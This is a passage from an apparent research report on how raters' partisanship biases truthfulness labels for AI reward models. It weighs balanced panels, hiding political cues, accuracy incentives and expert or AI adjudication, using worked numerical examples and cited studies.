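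Suppose $L_D$ is 0.50 and $L_R$ is 0.30. The shared lean is then 0.40 and the party effect is 0.10. If the effect grows in proportion to a panel's imbalance, a panel of 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans has a lean of about 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46. In this invented example, most of the lean would remain whichever party the raters came from.

The shared lean could come from the base model, from the answers being compared, or from judgments that both parties share. Training more copies on random choices between the same answers would help separate these sources. Random choices contain no preferences, so any lean that remains when averaged over many such copies must come from the base model, the training process or the test statements. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much the lean depends on pretraining.

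Both panels' reward models inherit the same values from the base model, so subtracting one model's lean from the other's should largely cancel out those values. But if the models are trained on only a few thousand comparisons, the raters might influence them too little for party to show. The experiment would then understate the effect of raters' party on a commercial reward model, which is trained on far more comparisons.

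## Does a politically balanced panel solve the problem?

If raters' politics affect truthfulness labels, an obvious remedy is to balance the panel politically. A developer can recruit equal numbers of raters from each side, or weight the existing panel's labels so that each side counts equally.

Recruiting a balanced panel takes effort because the two sides may not volunteer equally. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) wanted 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives to rate each of 368 news articles. In the version of the task that required raters to look for evidence, 247 liberals took part but only 146 conservatives. The typical conservative therefore rated 17 articles and the typical liberal 11. Each side supplied the same number of ratings, but one unusual conservative could affect the results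 more than one unusual liberal.

Weighting changes how much each label counts. In a panel of 80 liberals and 20 conservatives, the developer gives each liberal's comparisons a weight of 0.625 and each conservative's a weight of 2.5, so that each side contributes half the total. The weight multiplies that comparison's term in the quantity that reward model training minimizes. Weighting also increases random error. By the standard survey formula, the effective number of labels is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so 100 weighted labels here are equivalent to 64 unweighted ones.

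Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend testing survey weights on training data, but they warn that weights work only if the developer has recorded the traits that influence both who becomes a labeler and how they label. For example, conservatives who rate AI answers for a living may be younger than most conservatives, and giving their labels more weight wouldn't add the views of older conservatives.

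A panel with equal numbers from each party can also have more strong partisans on one side. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) recruited as many Republicans as Democrats for *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*. In their final sample, 66% of the Democrats were strong partisans, compared with 42% of the Republicans.

### What balance removes and what it leaves

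In the worked example, every rater has a political shift of 0.59 and a discernment of 1.10 for easier claims or 0.3 for hard ones. On easier claims, the half of a 50/50 panel whose side the truth favors picks the truth 88.3% of the time, and the other half picks it 64.0% of the time. The whole panel picks the truth in 76.1% of comparisons, whichever side it favors, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.761/0.239) = 1.16.

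| Claims | Panel | Gap when the truth favors the left | Gap when the truth favors the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (d′ = 1.10) | 80% left, 20% right | 1.62 | 0.79 |
| Easier | 50/50 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Easier | No political shift | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Hard (d′ = 0.3) | 80% left, 20% right | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| Hard | 50/50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hard | No political shift | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Balancing the panel removes the political asymmetry, and on hard claims the reward model no longer scores the falsehood above the truth. But the labels don't become more accurate overall. If each side is right equally often, the balanced panel and the 80/20 panel both pick the truth 76.1% of the time on easier claims, though most of the 80/20 panel's errors are on truths that favor the right. A panel with no political shift would pick the truth 78.1% of the time. The balanced panel is less accurate because politics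 makes raters 10 percentage points more accurate when the truth favors their side and 14 points less accurate when it favors the other.

The even spread does help after training. Under the two-answer model described earlier, with β = 3, a model trained on the balanced panel's labels gives the false answer to 3.0% of easier questions, whichever side the truth favors. A model trained on the 80/20 panel's labels averages about 4.6%, and most of its errors are on questions where the truth favors the right.

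These results assume that both sides lean equally hard. Suppose that side A's raters have a shift of $s_A$ and side B's a smaller shift of $s_B$, and that the truth favors B. The truth's lead in perceived evidence is $d' - s_A$ for A's raters and $d' + s_B$ for B's. A 50/50 panel picks the falsehood more often than the truth when those two numbers add up to less than zero, which means

$$d' < \frac{s_A - s_B}{2}$$

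With shifts of 0.9 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.3. On hard claims, the gap is 0.62 for truths that favor A and zero for truths that favor B. On easier claims, the gaps are 1.50 and 0.83, almost as lopsided as those from the 80/20 panel.

Balance also can't correct a mistake that both sides make. Resnick and colleagues describe the ratings within each group as sharing an offset from the truth. Averaging over two groups cancels their offsets only if they are equal and opposite, so a misconception common to liberals and conservatives stays in the label. As explained earlier, balance doesn't prevent the sycophancy that can arise when people rate answers to their own prompts either.

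### Balanced crowds compared with fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of balanced panels. Facebook gave the team 796 articles that its algorithms had picked out, partly because they seemed likely to be misleading. The team dropped dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then chose 207 of the rest at random. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, spending about 36 seconds on each.

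About 100 people rated each article, so the team could simulate smaller crowds. For every size from 2 to 26, they drew equal numbers of raters who preferred the Democrats and raters who preferred the Republicans, averaged their ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times.

With eight raters who also saw the publisher's name, the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers. With 22 raters, the crowd's correlation rose to 0.66.

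They also measured how well the crowd separated true articles from the rest, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article that most fact-checkers did not call true. The AUC leveled off at 0.86 with about 26 raters, or at 0.83 when raters didn't see the publisher. It was at least 0.90 for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 0.78 for the others. Results for political articles were not significantly worse.

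That is impressive for 26 people who did no research. But as Resnick and colleagues point out, the comparison with fact-checkers slightly favors the crowd, because the crowd had to predict the average of three fact-checkers, which varies less than one person's rating, while each fact-checker had to predict another individual. When both had to predict a single fact-checker, the crowd did slightly worse than a fact-checker. The main results also don't separate truths that favor Democrats from truths that favor Republicans, so they show that a balanced crowd can be accurate but don't show that balance spread its errors evenly between the two.

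*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) got weaker results. Ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judged 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. The ordinary Americans made 12,883 judgments. In *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), two members of the team report that random crowds and ideologically balanced crowds both matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched it 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%, and the best machine-learning method for combining ratings reached 68%.

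Sanderson and Tucker offer several reasons for the difference. Their articles were new, while many of the Facebook articles were months or years old and their accuracy was well established. All of Sanderson and Tucker's articles came from unreliable sites, and their raters read whole articles. Chance may have contributed too, since a percentage based on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

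Resnick and colleagues reused articles from both studies and tested how well crowds predicted each of four journalists' ratings. About eight raters who only read the article did as well as one journalist. When raters had to search for evidence first, 15 did as well as three journalists. Searching also raised the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings of political articles from the Facebook set, from 0.69 to 0.81. However, more people failed the entry test for the search version, so those who remained may already have been more careful. Even with searching, 54 raters couldn't match three journalists on those political articles.

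A chatbot's answer about yesterday's news resembles the articles that Godel and colleagues used, while an answer about the 2008 financial crisis is more like the older Facebook articles. The subject also matters. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking on X, cites earlier work in which crowds agreed more closely with journalists than with scientists. Balanced crowds may therefore be less reliable on technical questions such as vaccine safety.

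All these results depend on averaging. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), American crowd workers judged politicians' statements. Individual workers had low agreement with one another, but their combined answers matched experts' judgments well. Allen and colleagues also caution that individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

### Twenty-six raters or one?

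Preference data rarely allow that much averaging. MultiPref is unusual in having four annotations per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four for training, to imitate ordinary practice. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) likewise assumes in its mathematical model that a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. The whole pool of annotators can also be small. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labeling for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of public reward models. A balanced pool of that size would have fewer than ten people on each side.

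Even when the pool of raters is politically balanced, the panel for a given comparison can be unbalanced. If only one rater judges each comparison, each label comes from one side. If four raters are drawn at random from a 50/50 pool, the chance of getting two from each side is only 37.5%, and the chance that all four share the same politics is 12.5%.

This matters little for features that recur in thousands of comparisons, such as a politically slanted tone, because the reward model averages over many raters from both sides. It matters more for individual facts, because a claim about one state's murder rate, for example, may appear in only one comparison, which leaves nothing to average. On the hard claims in the worked example, a single rater from a balanced pool picks the truth about 58% of the time. If raters err independently, the majority of a balanced panel of 26 picks it about 79%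 of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

Labeling every pair 26 times would be expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each labeled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, so 26 labels would cost $2.60 to $18.20 per pair. A developer could reserve the large panels for answers that make checkable political claims. It should also balance raters within each topic. If liberals judged the answers about immigration and conservatives judged those about taxes, the dataset would be balanced overall but not on either topic.

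### Are Democrats better at telling true from false?

The main objection to equal weights is that the two sides may not be equally good at judging truthfulness. Several American studies have found that Democrats are better than Republicans, on average, at telling true news from false. In the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, being Republican lowered discernment by 0.42, compared with an average discernment of 1.19. Allen and colleagues found that Democrats agreed with fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about nonpolitical articles.

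The data from Resnick and colleagues also show a difference. The table shows how many raters who searched for evidence were needed for their average rating to predict a journalist's rating as well as one or three other journalists did.

| Raters | To match one journalist | To match three journalists |
|---|---|---|
| All groups mixed | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Liberals only | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Conservatives only | 5.5 | More than 18 |

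Equal weights might make a panel less accurate. For example, suppose left-leaning raters have a discernment of 1.3, right-leaning raters have a discernment of 0.9, and both have the usual shift of 0.59. The next table shows how often each panel picks the truth over a falsehood that favors the other side.

| Panel | Truth favors the left | Truth favors the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left-leaning | 91% | 69% | 80% |
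| 50/50 | 75% | 77% | 76% |
| All right-leaning | 59% | 85% | 72% |

In this example, replacing an all-left panel with a balanced one raises accuracy on truths that favor the right by eight points and lowers accuracy on truths that favor the left by 16, so average accuracy falls by four. A developer who cares only about the average would choose the all-left panel, but one who wants errors spread evenly between the two sides would choose the balanced panel.

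A large balanced crowd may be only slightly less accurate than an all-Democratic one. With 26 raters, Allen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The less discerning raters' labels still carry some information, and averaging removes much of their noise. But an all-Democratic crowd needed only about half as many raters as a balanced one to match the agreement among fact-checkers, so balance probably reduces accuracy more in preference data, which usually has few raters per item.

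### Does the gap depend on the headlines?

Republicans might do worse on these tests because more of the false headlines favor their party. Of the 70 false headlines Dobbs and colleagues used, 54 favored Republicans and 16 favored Democrats. A Republican who believed every headline favoring their party would make far more mistakes than a Democrat who did the same. The team therefore repeated the analysis with 64 headlines, 16 true and 16 false for each party.

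Democrats were still more discerning, and their advantage was larger on headlines that favored Republicans. But the party difference was smaller than with all the headlines. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation linked to party, was 0.13 instead of 0.26. The two analyses weren't identical, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the original gap came from the choice of headlines.

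Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, tried to make the selection of items less arbitrary. He drew 80 items at random from two collections, one of about 775,000 articles from Google News and one of 710 items that fact-checkers had rated. He had 1,393 Americans each rate the accuracy of eight items on a scale from 0 to 6. Extremely liberal participants rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, while extremely conservative participants rated them 0.6 points higher.

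But liberals were also more influenced by whether an item suited their politics. The regression implies that extremely liberal participants rated concordant items about 0.56 points higher than discordant ones, while the most conservative participants showed no reliable difference. When Clemm von Hohenberg analyzed more politically balanced subsets of items, both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear.

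He also reanalyzed an influential earlier experiment with 24 headlines, in which Democrats had been more discerning. He repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 at random, keeping the balance of true and false and of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican headlines. Democrats were significantly more discerning in only 49.2% of the draws. Even with a balanced set, then, the result can depend on which headlines the researchers chose.

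The two studies conflict over whether the gap in discernment survives balancing. Dobbs and colleagues had each person judge all 64 balanced headlines, which measures individuals much better than eight items can. Clemm von Hohenberg's random sampling better represents the news people might encounter, including its surplus of false stories that suit conservatives. A chatbot's mistakes may not lean that way. If they favor both sides about equally, the balanced headlines are the better guide, and the gap is probably smaller than the unbalanced studies suggest.

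The two sides' leans cancel only if they are equally strong, and findings also differ on which side's is stronger. Clemm von Hohenberg found a stronger lean among liberals. In the balanced headlines used by Dobbs and colleagues, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call pro-Republican headlines true, but the parties didn't differ significantly on pro-Democratic ones. The meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, which covers many more headlines than either study, found no clear difference between the parties' leans, so it is reasonable to start by assuming they are roughly equal. A developer could test that assumption by giving its own raters a balanced set of claims whose truth is already known.

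### Accuracy by whose standard?

The standard used to judge raters' accuracy might itself favor one side. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, journalists' ratings were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Liberals may have judged the articles more accurately, or the journalists may have shared a liberal bias. The team says it can't distinguish these explanations with its data. A developer that dropped conservative raters for disagreeing with journalists could therefore be removing errors or adding a bias.

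This doubt is weaker for plain facts, because a reader can check a published budget figure without trusting journalists' politics. It is stronger when the question is whether an article might mislead even though each sentence is accurate, which is what Resnick's raters had to judge.

A balanced panel may also be worth some loss of accuracy because people are more likely to trust it. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. They argue that nobody could accuse a balanced crowd of liberal bias.

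Whether trust should affect the choice of raters depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who provide evidence from those who have authority to decide. If raters provide evidence about a fact, the developer should choose those best placed to know it. If they decide a question on the public's behalf, they should be a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into parts and choosing the raters for each accordingly.

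By this reasoning, a representative panel should help decide whether an answer about abortion shows enough respect for both positions, but evidence should decide whether it gives the correct number of abortions. Weighting the parties equally on the factual question has to be justified differently, on the grounds that the two sides' errors partly cancel. That justification holds only to the extent that the two sides' biases are equally strong.

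A developer could get both balance and ability by selecting equal numbers of knowledgeable raters from each party. Allen and colleagues found that, in both parties, people with more political knowledge agreed more with fact-checkers. Knowledge wouldn't necessarily make raters less partisan, though, because Sultan and colleagues found that analytical people were more influenced by whether a claim fit their politics.

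### Other parties, other countries and private opinions

Even in the United States, many people belong to neither side. Allen and colleagues had people rate their party preference on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone counted as a Democrat or a Republican. Resnick and colleagues put anyone whose party and ideology didn't match into a third group of moderates. Dobbs and colleagues didn't recruit independents at all. A developer has to choose one of these approaches, so someone who counts as a Republican in one panel could be left out of another.

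With more than two parties, equal weights no longer guarantee balance. If three of a country's five parties are on the left, giving each party the same weight gives the left 60% of the panel. Giving each side half the panel fixes this, but not every dispute is between left and right. If a claim embarrasses one party and pleases the other four, the panel is again close to 80/20 against that party's supporters.

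A balanced panel also differs from a representative one. Where one ethnic or religious group forms a large majority, it would dominate a representative panel. Allen and colleagues note that America's two parties are roughly equal in size, and warn that elsewhere a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true.

Raters often live in a different country from the people whose politics they judge. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that 22% of the InstructGPT labelers were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. Asking these labelers whether they prefer Democrats or Republicans might not reveal much, and balancing the panel by the parties they support at home wouldn't balance its views on American gun laws. A developer could instead ask raters about the issues in the answers they will judge.

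All of this requires developers to ask workers about their politics and store the answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that some crowd workers already give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. Weighting magnifies the resulting error. Suppose a panel has 80 liberals and 20 conservatives, and five of the liberals say they are conservative. The developer counts 75 liberals and 25 conservatives and weights each group to half. Because a fifth of the reported conservatives are liberals, the weighted panel is 60% liberal. If the developer pays extra to attract scarce conservatives, more people will have a reason to misreport their politics.

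## Does hiding political cues or rewarding accuracy help?

A balanced panel leaves each rater's political bias in place and relies on the two sides' errors canceling out. Developers could instead try to reduce the bias, either by blinding, which hides cues that could trigger a political judgment, or by giving raters a reason to care about accuracy, such as a bonus for correct labels.

### What a developer can hide

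| Hidden cue | How it could let politics into the label |
|---|---|
| Source, such as a news site that the answer cites | The rater trusts or distrusts the outlet because of its politics |
| Name of the AI model | The rater thinks of the company as left-wing or right-wing |
| User's stated politics | The rater sides with or against the person asking |
| Names of parties and politicians in the text | The rater judges the party instead of the claim |
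| Other raters' votes | The rater copies the majority, or people from the same party |

The model's name is the easiest cue to hide, and annotators usually don't see it anyway. Hiding other raters' votes is also easy, and it preserves the benefit of a large panel, because averaging works best when raters make their mistakes independently.

Raters sometimes need political cues to check an answer. If a registered Democrat asks whether they can vote in a Republican primary, the rater needs to know the user's party, and nobody can check "Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterms" with the party name removed. Hiding the user's politics from raters also doesn't change an answer that the model has already tailored to the user, and it is impossible when the rater wrote the prompt.

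Even if a developer removes every name, the content often reveals which side a claim favors. "Tax cuts pay for themselves" mentions no party, but an American who follows politics will recognize whose argument it is. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had language models write articles from a Democratic, Republican or neutral perspective. Human annotators identified the intended slant 75% of the time. When the models chose between the articles without being told the slant, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the Democratic one over the Republican one 76% of the time. These articles were slanted deliberately, so ordinary chatbot answers may be harder to place. But participants in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw a left-leaning slant in most models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

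### Experiments that hid or added cues

Allen and colleagues showed half of their participants the web domain of each article's publisher. This raised the correlation between the crowd's and the fact-checkers' ratings by 0.03 to 0.06, though the difference was significant only with at least 24 raters per article. The crowd's agreement with the fact-checkers stopped being significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another at eight raters when the publisher was shown and at 12 when it was hidden. Hiding the publisher therefore removed a little useful information. However, the crowds were politically balanced, so partisan reactions to the publishers could have canceled out in the averages.

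In one of the four experiments in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023), 921 Americans judged 16 political headlines, half of them true, with or without the name of the website. According to the paper's supplement, website names improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (p = 0.003) but had no detectable effect on partisan bias (p = 0.931). The names probably helped because true headlines tend to come from outlets people recognize. The benefit may depend on the headlines, because Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis found no clear effect of showing sources.

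A citation in a chatbot's answer could help raters in the same way, but it could also mislead them, since a model can cite a respectable source for a claim it doesn't support. Letting raters open the citation seems better than hiding it or showing only the outlet's name.

Some evidence supports leaving out politicians' names. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans about economic statistics in 2008 and mentioned President George W. Bush in the questions for a random half of respondents. Mentioning Bush seemed to make answers more partisan, but the estimate was imprecise (a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.09).

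Names may matter less when an AI system does the rating. In *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts in which two countries had swapped roles. Hiding the countries' names barely changed its scores. Their agreement with the original scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 when Claude repeated the task with the names visible. But Claude was looking for unequal treatment rather than judging truth.

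Researchers can also test the effect of political cues by adding them instead of hiding them. In *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023) gave people neutral news articles labeled "leans left", "leans right" or "leans center", or with no label. Liberals rated the articles less credible when they were labeled "leans right" (4.64 on a seven-point scale) than when they had no label (5.24). This difference was statistically significant, but the overall effect of the labels on liberals fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and conservatives showed no clear effect. A second study, with 616 people and articles that really were slanted, found no consistent effect on credibility.

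Political agreement also affects ratings when no publisher is named. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) had 1,353 people judge fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians, presented without a news outlet's name. Participants were much more willing to call a statement true when it fitted their politics. Hiding cues unrelated to accuracy, such as the model's name, is therefore worthwhile but unlikely to remove most of the effect of political agreement.

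### Motives, prior beliefs and cheerleading

How to reduce the rest of the effect depends on whether it comes from motivated reasoning or from partisans' different prior beliefs. Motivated raters might stop searching their memory once they find a fact that supports a claim they like, or look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike.

Raters with different beliefs can disagree without any such motive, because they have learned different things from different news sources. Bayes' rule describes how a reasonable person should respond to evidence:

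$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

Suppose an answer includes the claim that crime fell under a certain mayor. Before reading it, one rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the claim is true and another thinks 30%. Both then see a news report that they consider three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The first rater's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%, and the second's rise from 0.43 to 1.29, or 56%. They still disagree by 26 percentage points, although neither has reasoned badly. If they instead see official statistics that they consider 30 times as likely if the claim is true, they end up at 98% and 93%.

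The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching people judge claims. A conservative who dismisses a report in a liberal newspaper may be protecting a belief or may sincerely think the newspaper is unreliable.

A third possibility is that people choose an answer because it makes their party look good, even though they doubt it. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading. A rater who does this has accurate information but doesn't put it in the label.

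### How payment separates the explanations

Paying people for correct answers makes them care more about accuracy but doesn't give them new knowledge, provided they can't look the answers up. If partisans disagree only because they hold different beliefs, paying them shouldn't change how much they disagree. If the disagreement shrinks, some of it came from motives other than accuracy, whether conscious or not.

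Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, set out the logic in a simple model. A person chooses between an answer that flatters their party and one that doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability they give to the flattering answer being correct, $c$ the satisfaction they get from cheering for their party, and $I$ the payment for a correct answer. Both $c$ and $I$ are measured relative to the satisfaction of answering truthfully. The person gives the flattering answer when

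$$c > (1 + I)(1 - 2p)$$

Suppose someone has $c$ = 0.5 and thinks the flattering answer has only a 30% chance of being correct. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4, so they give the flattering answer. With a payment of $I$ = 1, the right-hand side rises to 0.8, and they switch to the answer they believe.

Suppose they think the two answers are equally likely. The right-hand side is then zero whatever the payment, so they lose nothing by cheering. A partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers therefore doesn't prove that the two parties hold different beliefs. Some people may be unsure, or may enjoy cheering too much for a small payment to matter.

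### What the payments changed

Bullock and colleagues ran two experiments in which they asked about topics such as unemployment and war casualties. In the second, they also paid some participants for answering "don't know", to make people who were unsure less likely to pick the answer that favored their party. Prior and colleagues paid people $1 or $2 for each correct answer about economic statistics. Rathje and colleagues offered up to $1 for judging 16 headlines.

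Paying people for accuracy might work less well when claims are unfamiliar, because they can't rely on facts they already know. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested this with 20 short statements based on academic findings that few participants would have known. They reversed half of the statements to make them false.

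| Experiment | Reward | Fall in partisan difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | $0.10 to $1 per correct answer | 60% |
| Same, with "don't know" | Also 20–33% of that amount for "don't know" | 80% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | $1 or $2 per correct answer | 47% |
| Rathje and colleagues, four experiments | Up to $1 in total | About 30% |
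| Stein and colleagues, first study | $0.10 gained or lost per answer | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, second study | $1.50 gained or lost per answer | 22% |

The teams measured partisan differences in different ways, so small gaps between these percentages mean little. Payment reduced partisan differences in every experiment, which is hard to explain if partisans disagree only because of what they already believe. But much of the difference remained, especially for headlines and unfamiliar claims.

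The 80% figure overstates the effect of paying for "don't know" answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.145 without payment, 0.058 with payment for correct answers, and 0.028 with payment for "don't know" as well. The researchers placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one automatically narrowed the gap. About 48% of the answers were "don't know". If people were equally likely to choose it whatever their views, this scoring alone would have cut the gap from 0.058 to about 0.030, close to the observed 0.028. The people who did answer were therefore probably about as divided as those paid only for correct answers. A developer who adds a "can't tell" button could likewise remove many unreliable labels without making the remaining ones less partisan.

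The headline experiments also show which judgments changed. These are the percentages of headlines that participants called true, from the combined data of 2,092 people in the four experiments by Rathje and colleagues:

| Headlines | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| True, concordant | 62% | 67% |
| True, discordant | 37% | 52% |
| False, concordant | 32% | 31% |
| False, discordant | 12% | 16% |

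Payment mostly made people more willing to believe true news that suited the other side. It didn't significantly change their belief in false news, including false news that suited their own side.

Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a political shift of 0.66 without payment and 0.46 with it. With the smaller shift, an 80/20 panel starts to reward falsehoods when discernment falls below about 0.28 instead of 0.41, so payment would protect some hard claims but not the hardest. (This assumes that payment changes how convincing the claims seem, and not just how readily people call them true.)

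Paying for correct answers may help explain why Sultan and colleagues found a much smaller shift in 2022 than Hubeny and colleagues did, though a 30% reduction couldn't explain the whole difference.

### Do people believe their partisan answers?

Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) concludes that when Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions differently, they often don't sincerely disagree. Stein and colleagues conclude that much belief in misinformation is sincere, because 66% to 78% of the partisan difference persisted in their first two studies.

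Their numbers are close to those of Rathje and colleagues, who emphasized the 30% that payment removed instead of the 70% that remained. They differ more from the results of the two earlier sets of experiments, probably in part because the material was different. People may have heard the unemployment rate and be able to recall it when money is at stake, but they have to rely on their general beliefs when asked about an academic study they have never come across.

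Stein and colleagues also tested whether people were only guessing in line with their politics. In their third study, participants neither gained nor lost money by calling a statement false. In one version, they earned $0.50 for calling a true statement true and lost $1.50 for calling a false one true, so answering "true" made financial sense only if they were at least 75% sure. Their partisan bias was only 39% lower for true statements and 44% lower for false ones than that of participants paid a flat fee, so many must have been fairly confident in their mistakes.

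Few people admit to cheerleading. According to the supplement to *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 4.5% of unpaid participants in one experiment said they had ever called an article true or false because they liked or disliked it, and 2.6% of paid participants said they had answered against their beliefs to earn the bonus. People may not notice or admit to doing this, but the low figures suggest that deliberate misreporting is not the main cause of partisan differences in headline experiments.

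The concordance effect can also change quickly. Nieman Lab describes a study of news quizzes around the 2020 US presidential election in which people chose between a true and a fake story, much as a rater chooses between two answers. They were 4% more likely to choose the true story if it favored their party, and 11% more likely in the days before the election. Long-held beliefs can't easily explain that rise, but new partisan claims during the campaign might. A developer could avoid this increase by not collecting political labels just before an election.

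A chatbot's mistakes about politics will often be unfamiliar to raters, like the statements Stein and colleagues used. Prior beliefs therefore probably explain more of the bias in truthfulness labels than in surveys about well-known statistics.

### Incentives for motives, evidence for mistaken beliefs

To the extent that raters' motives cause the bias, a developer can try to reduce it by paying for accuracy or asking for it. In 2008, Prior and colleagues told some participants that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Partisan bias, the percentage of answers with errors that favored a participant's party minus the percentage with errors that didn't, was 9.9 points without the message and 3.4 with it. Paying $2 per correct answer lowered it to 3.8. Asking without paying may work less well for news. When Rathje and colleagues stressed the value of accuracy and promised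 feedback, belief in true headlines that conflicted with participants' politics rose from 35% to 44%, but the drop in partisan bias was less than half as large as with payment and not statistically significant.

A developer can ask raters to be accurate without knowing the right answers, but paying them for accuracy requires knowing some of them. The developer could mix claims with known answers into the ordinary work and base bonuses on those claims, without telling raters which ones. The known answers would have to be sound, because raters paid to match fact-checkers have a reason to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts, including any bias in them.

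Paying raters to agree with one another would be easier, but it could backfire. In another experiment, Rathje and colleagues paid some people to identify headlines that members of their own party would like, and then paid them for accuracy too. These people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people paid only for accuracy. On a panel that leans one way, a bonus for matching the majority could similarly reward raters for predicting what that side believes.

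Incentives may work best with knowledgeable raters. In the 2008 study by Prior and colleagues, people who knew more about politics were more biased when they had no incentive to be accurate. Paying people or appealing to them to be accurate removed that pattern. The answers of people who knew little about politics hardly changed, presumably because they had no better answer to give.

Raters with mistaken beliefs need evidence and enough time to examine it. Extra seconds alone made little difference in the experiment by Sultan and colleagues, but searching for evidence brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together in the study by Resnick and colleagues. As the crime example shows, the evidence has to outweigh what raters already believe, and both sides have to trust it. A developer might therefore give raters the official crime figures alongside the answer and pay them for their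 reading time.

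## Should experts or AI graders decide what is true?

A developer could use expert adjudication instead of giving every rater evidence and time to read it. Trained fact-checkers or subject experts would then set the truthfulness label, or overrule the one that ordinary raters gave. A cheaper alternative is an AI grader, a language model used to judge other models' answers.

### An adjudication procedure

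For an AI answer, adjudication could work as follows:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, and set aside those that only express values.
2. Have ordinary raters check the factual claims. Pick out the ones they disagree about, plus a random sample of the rest, because raters with the same politics can agree on a mistake.
3. Send each of these claims to two or more experts with relevant sources. Hide the raters' votes and the name of the AI model.
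4. Have each expert work alone and record a verdict, the evidence for it and the date.
5. If the experts agree, use their verdict as the label. If they don't, record the claim as disputed.

Suppose an answer reads: "The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 in 2009. Another increase wouldn't cost any jobs. Congress should raise it again."

| Claim | Who judges it | Truthfulness label |
|---|---|---|
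| The minimum wage rose to $7.25 in 2009 | Ordinary raters, using a government website | Supported |
| Another increase wouldn't cost any jobs | Economists | Conflicting evidence |
| Congress should raise it again | Nobody | None |

Raters can still like or dislike the answer because of its last sentence, but this doesn't affect its truthfulness label. If they prefer an answer containing a refuted claim to an equally helpful one without it, the developer can reverse their choice.

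Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, turned the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions for AI systems. The instructions cover splitting up claims, assessing sources, checking that the sources are independent, and resolving conflicts between them. Their main test used four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The last is useful for political answers in which every sentence is accurate but the selection of facts is misleading.

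"Not enough information" has to be a separate verdict from "false." *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share found to be false stayed below 2%. An expert who treated every unconfirmed claim as false would have rejected more than 40% of the claims about the most obscure subjects.

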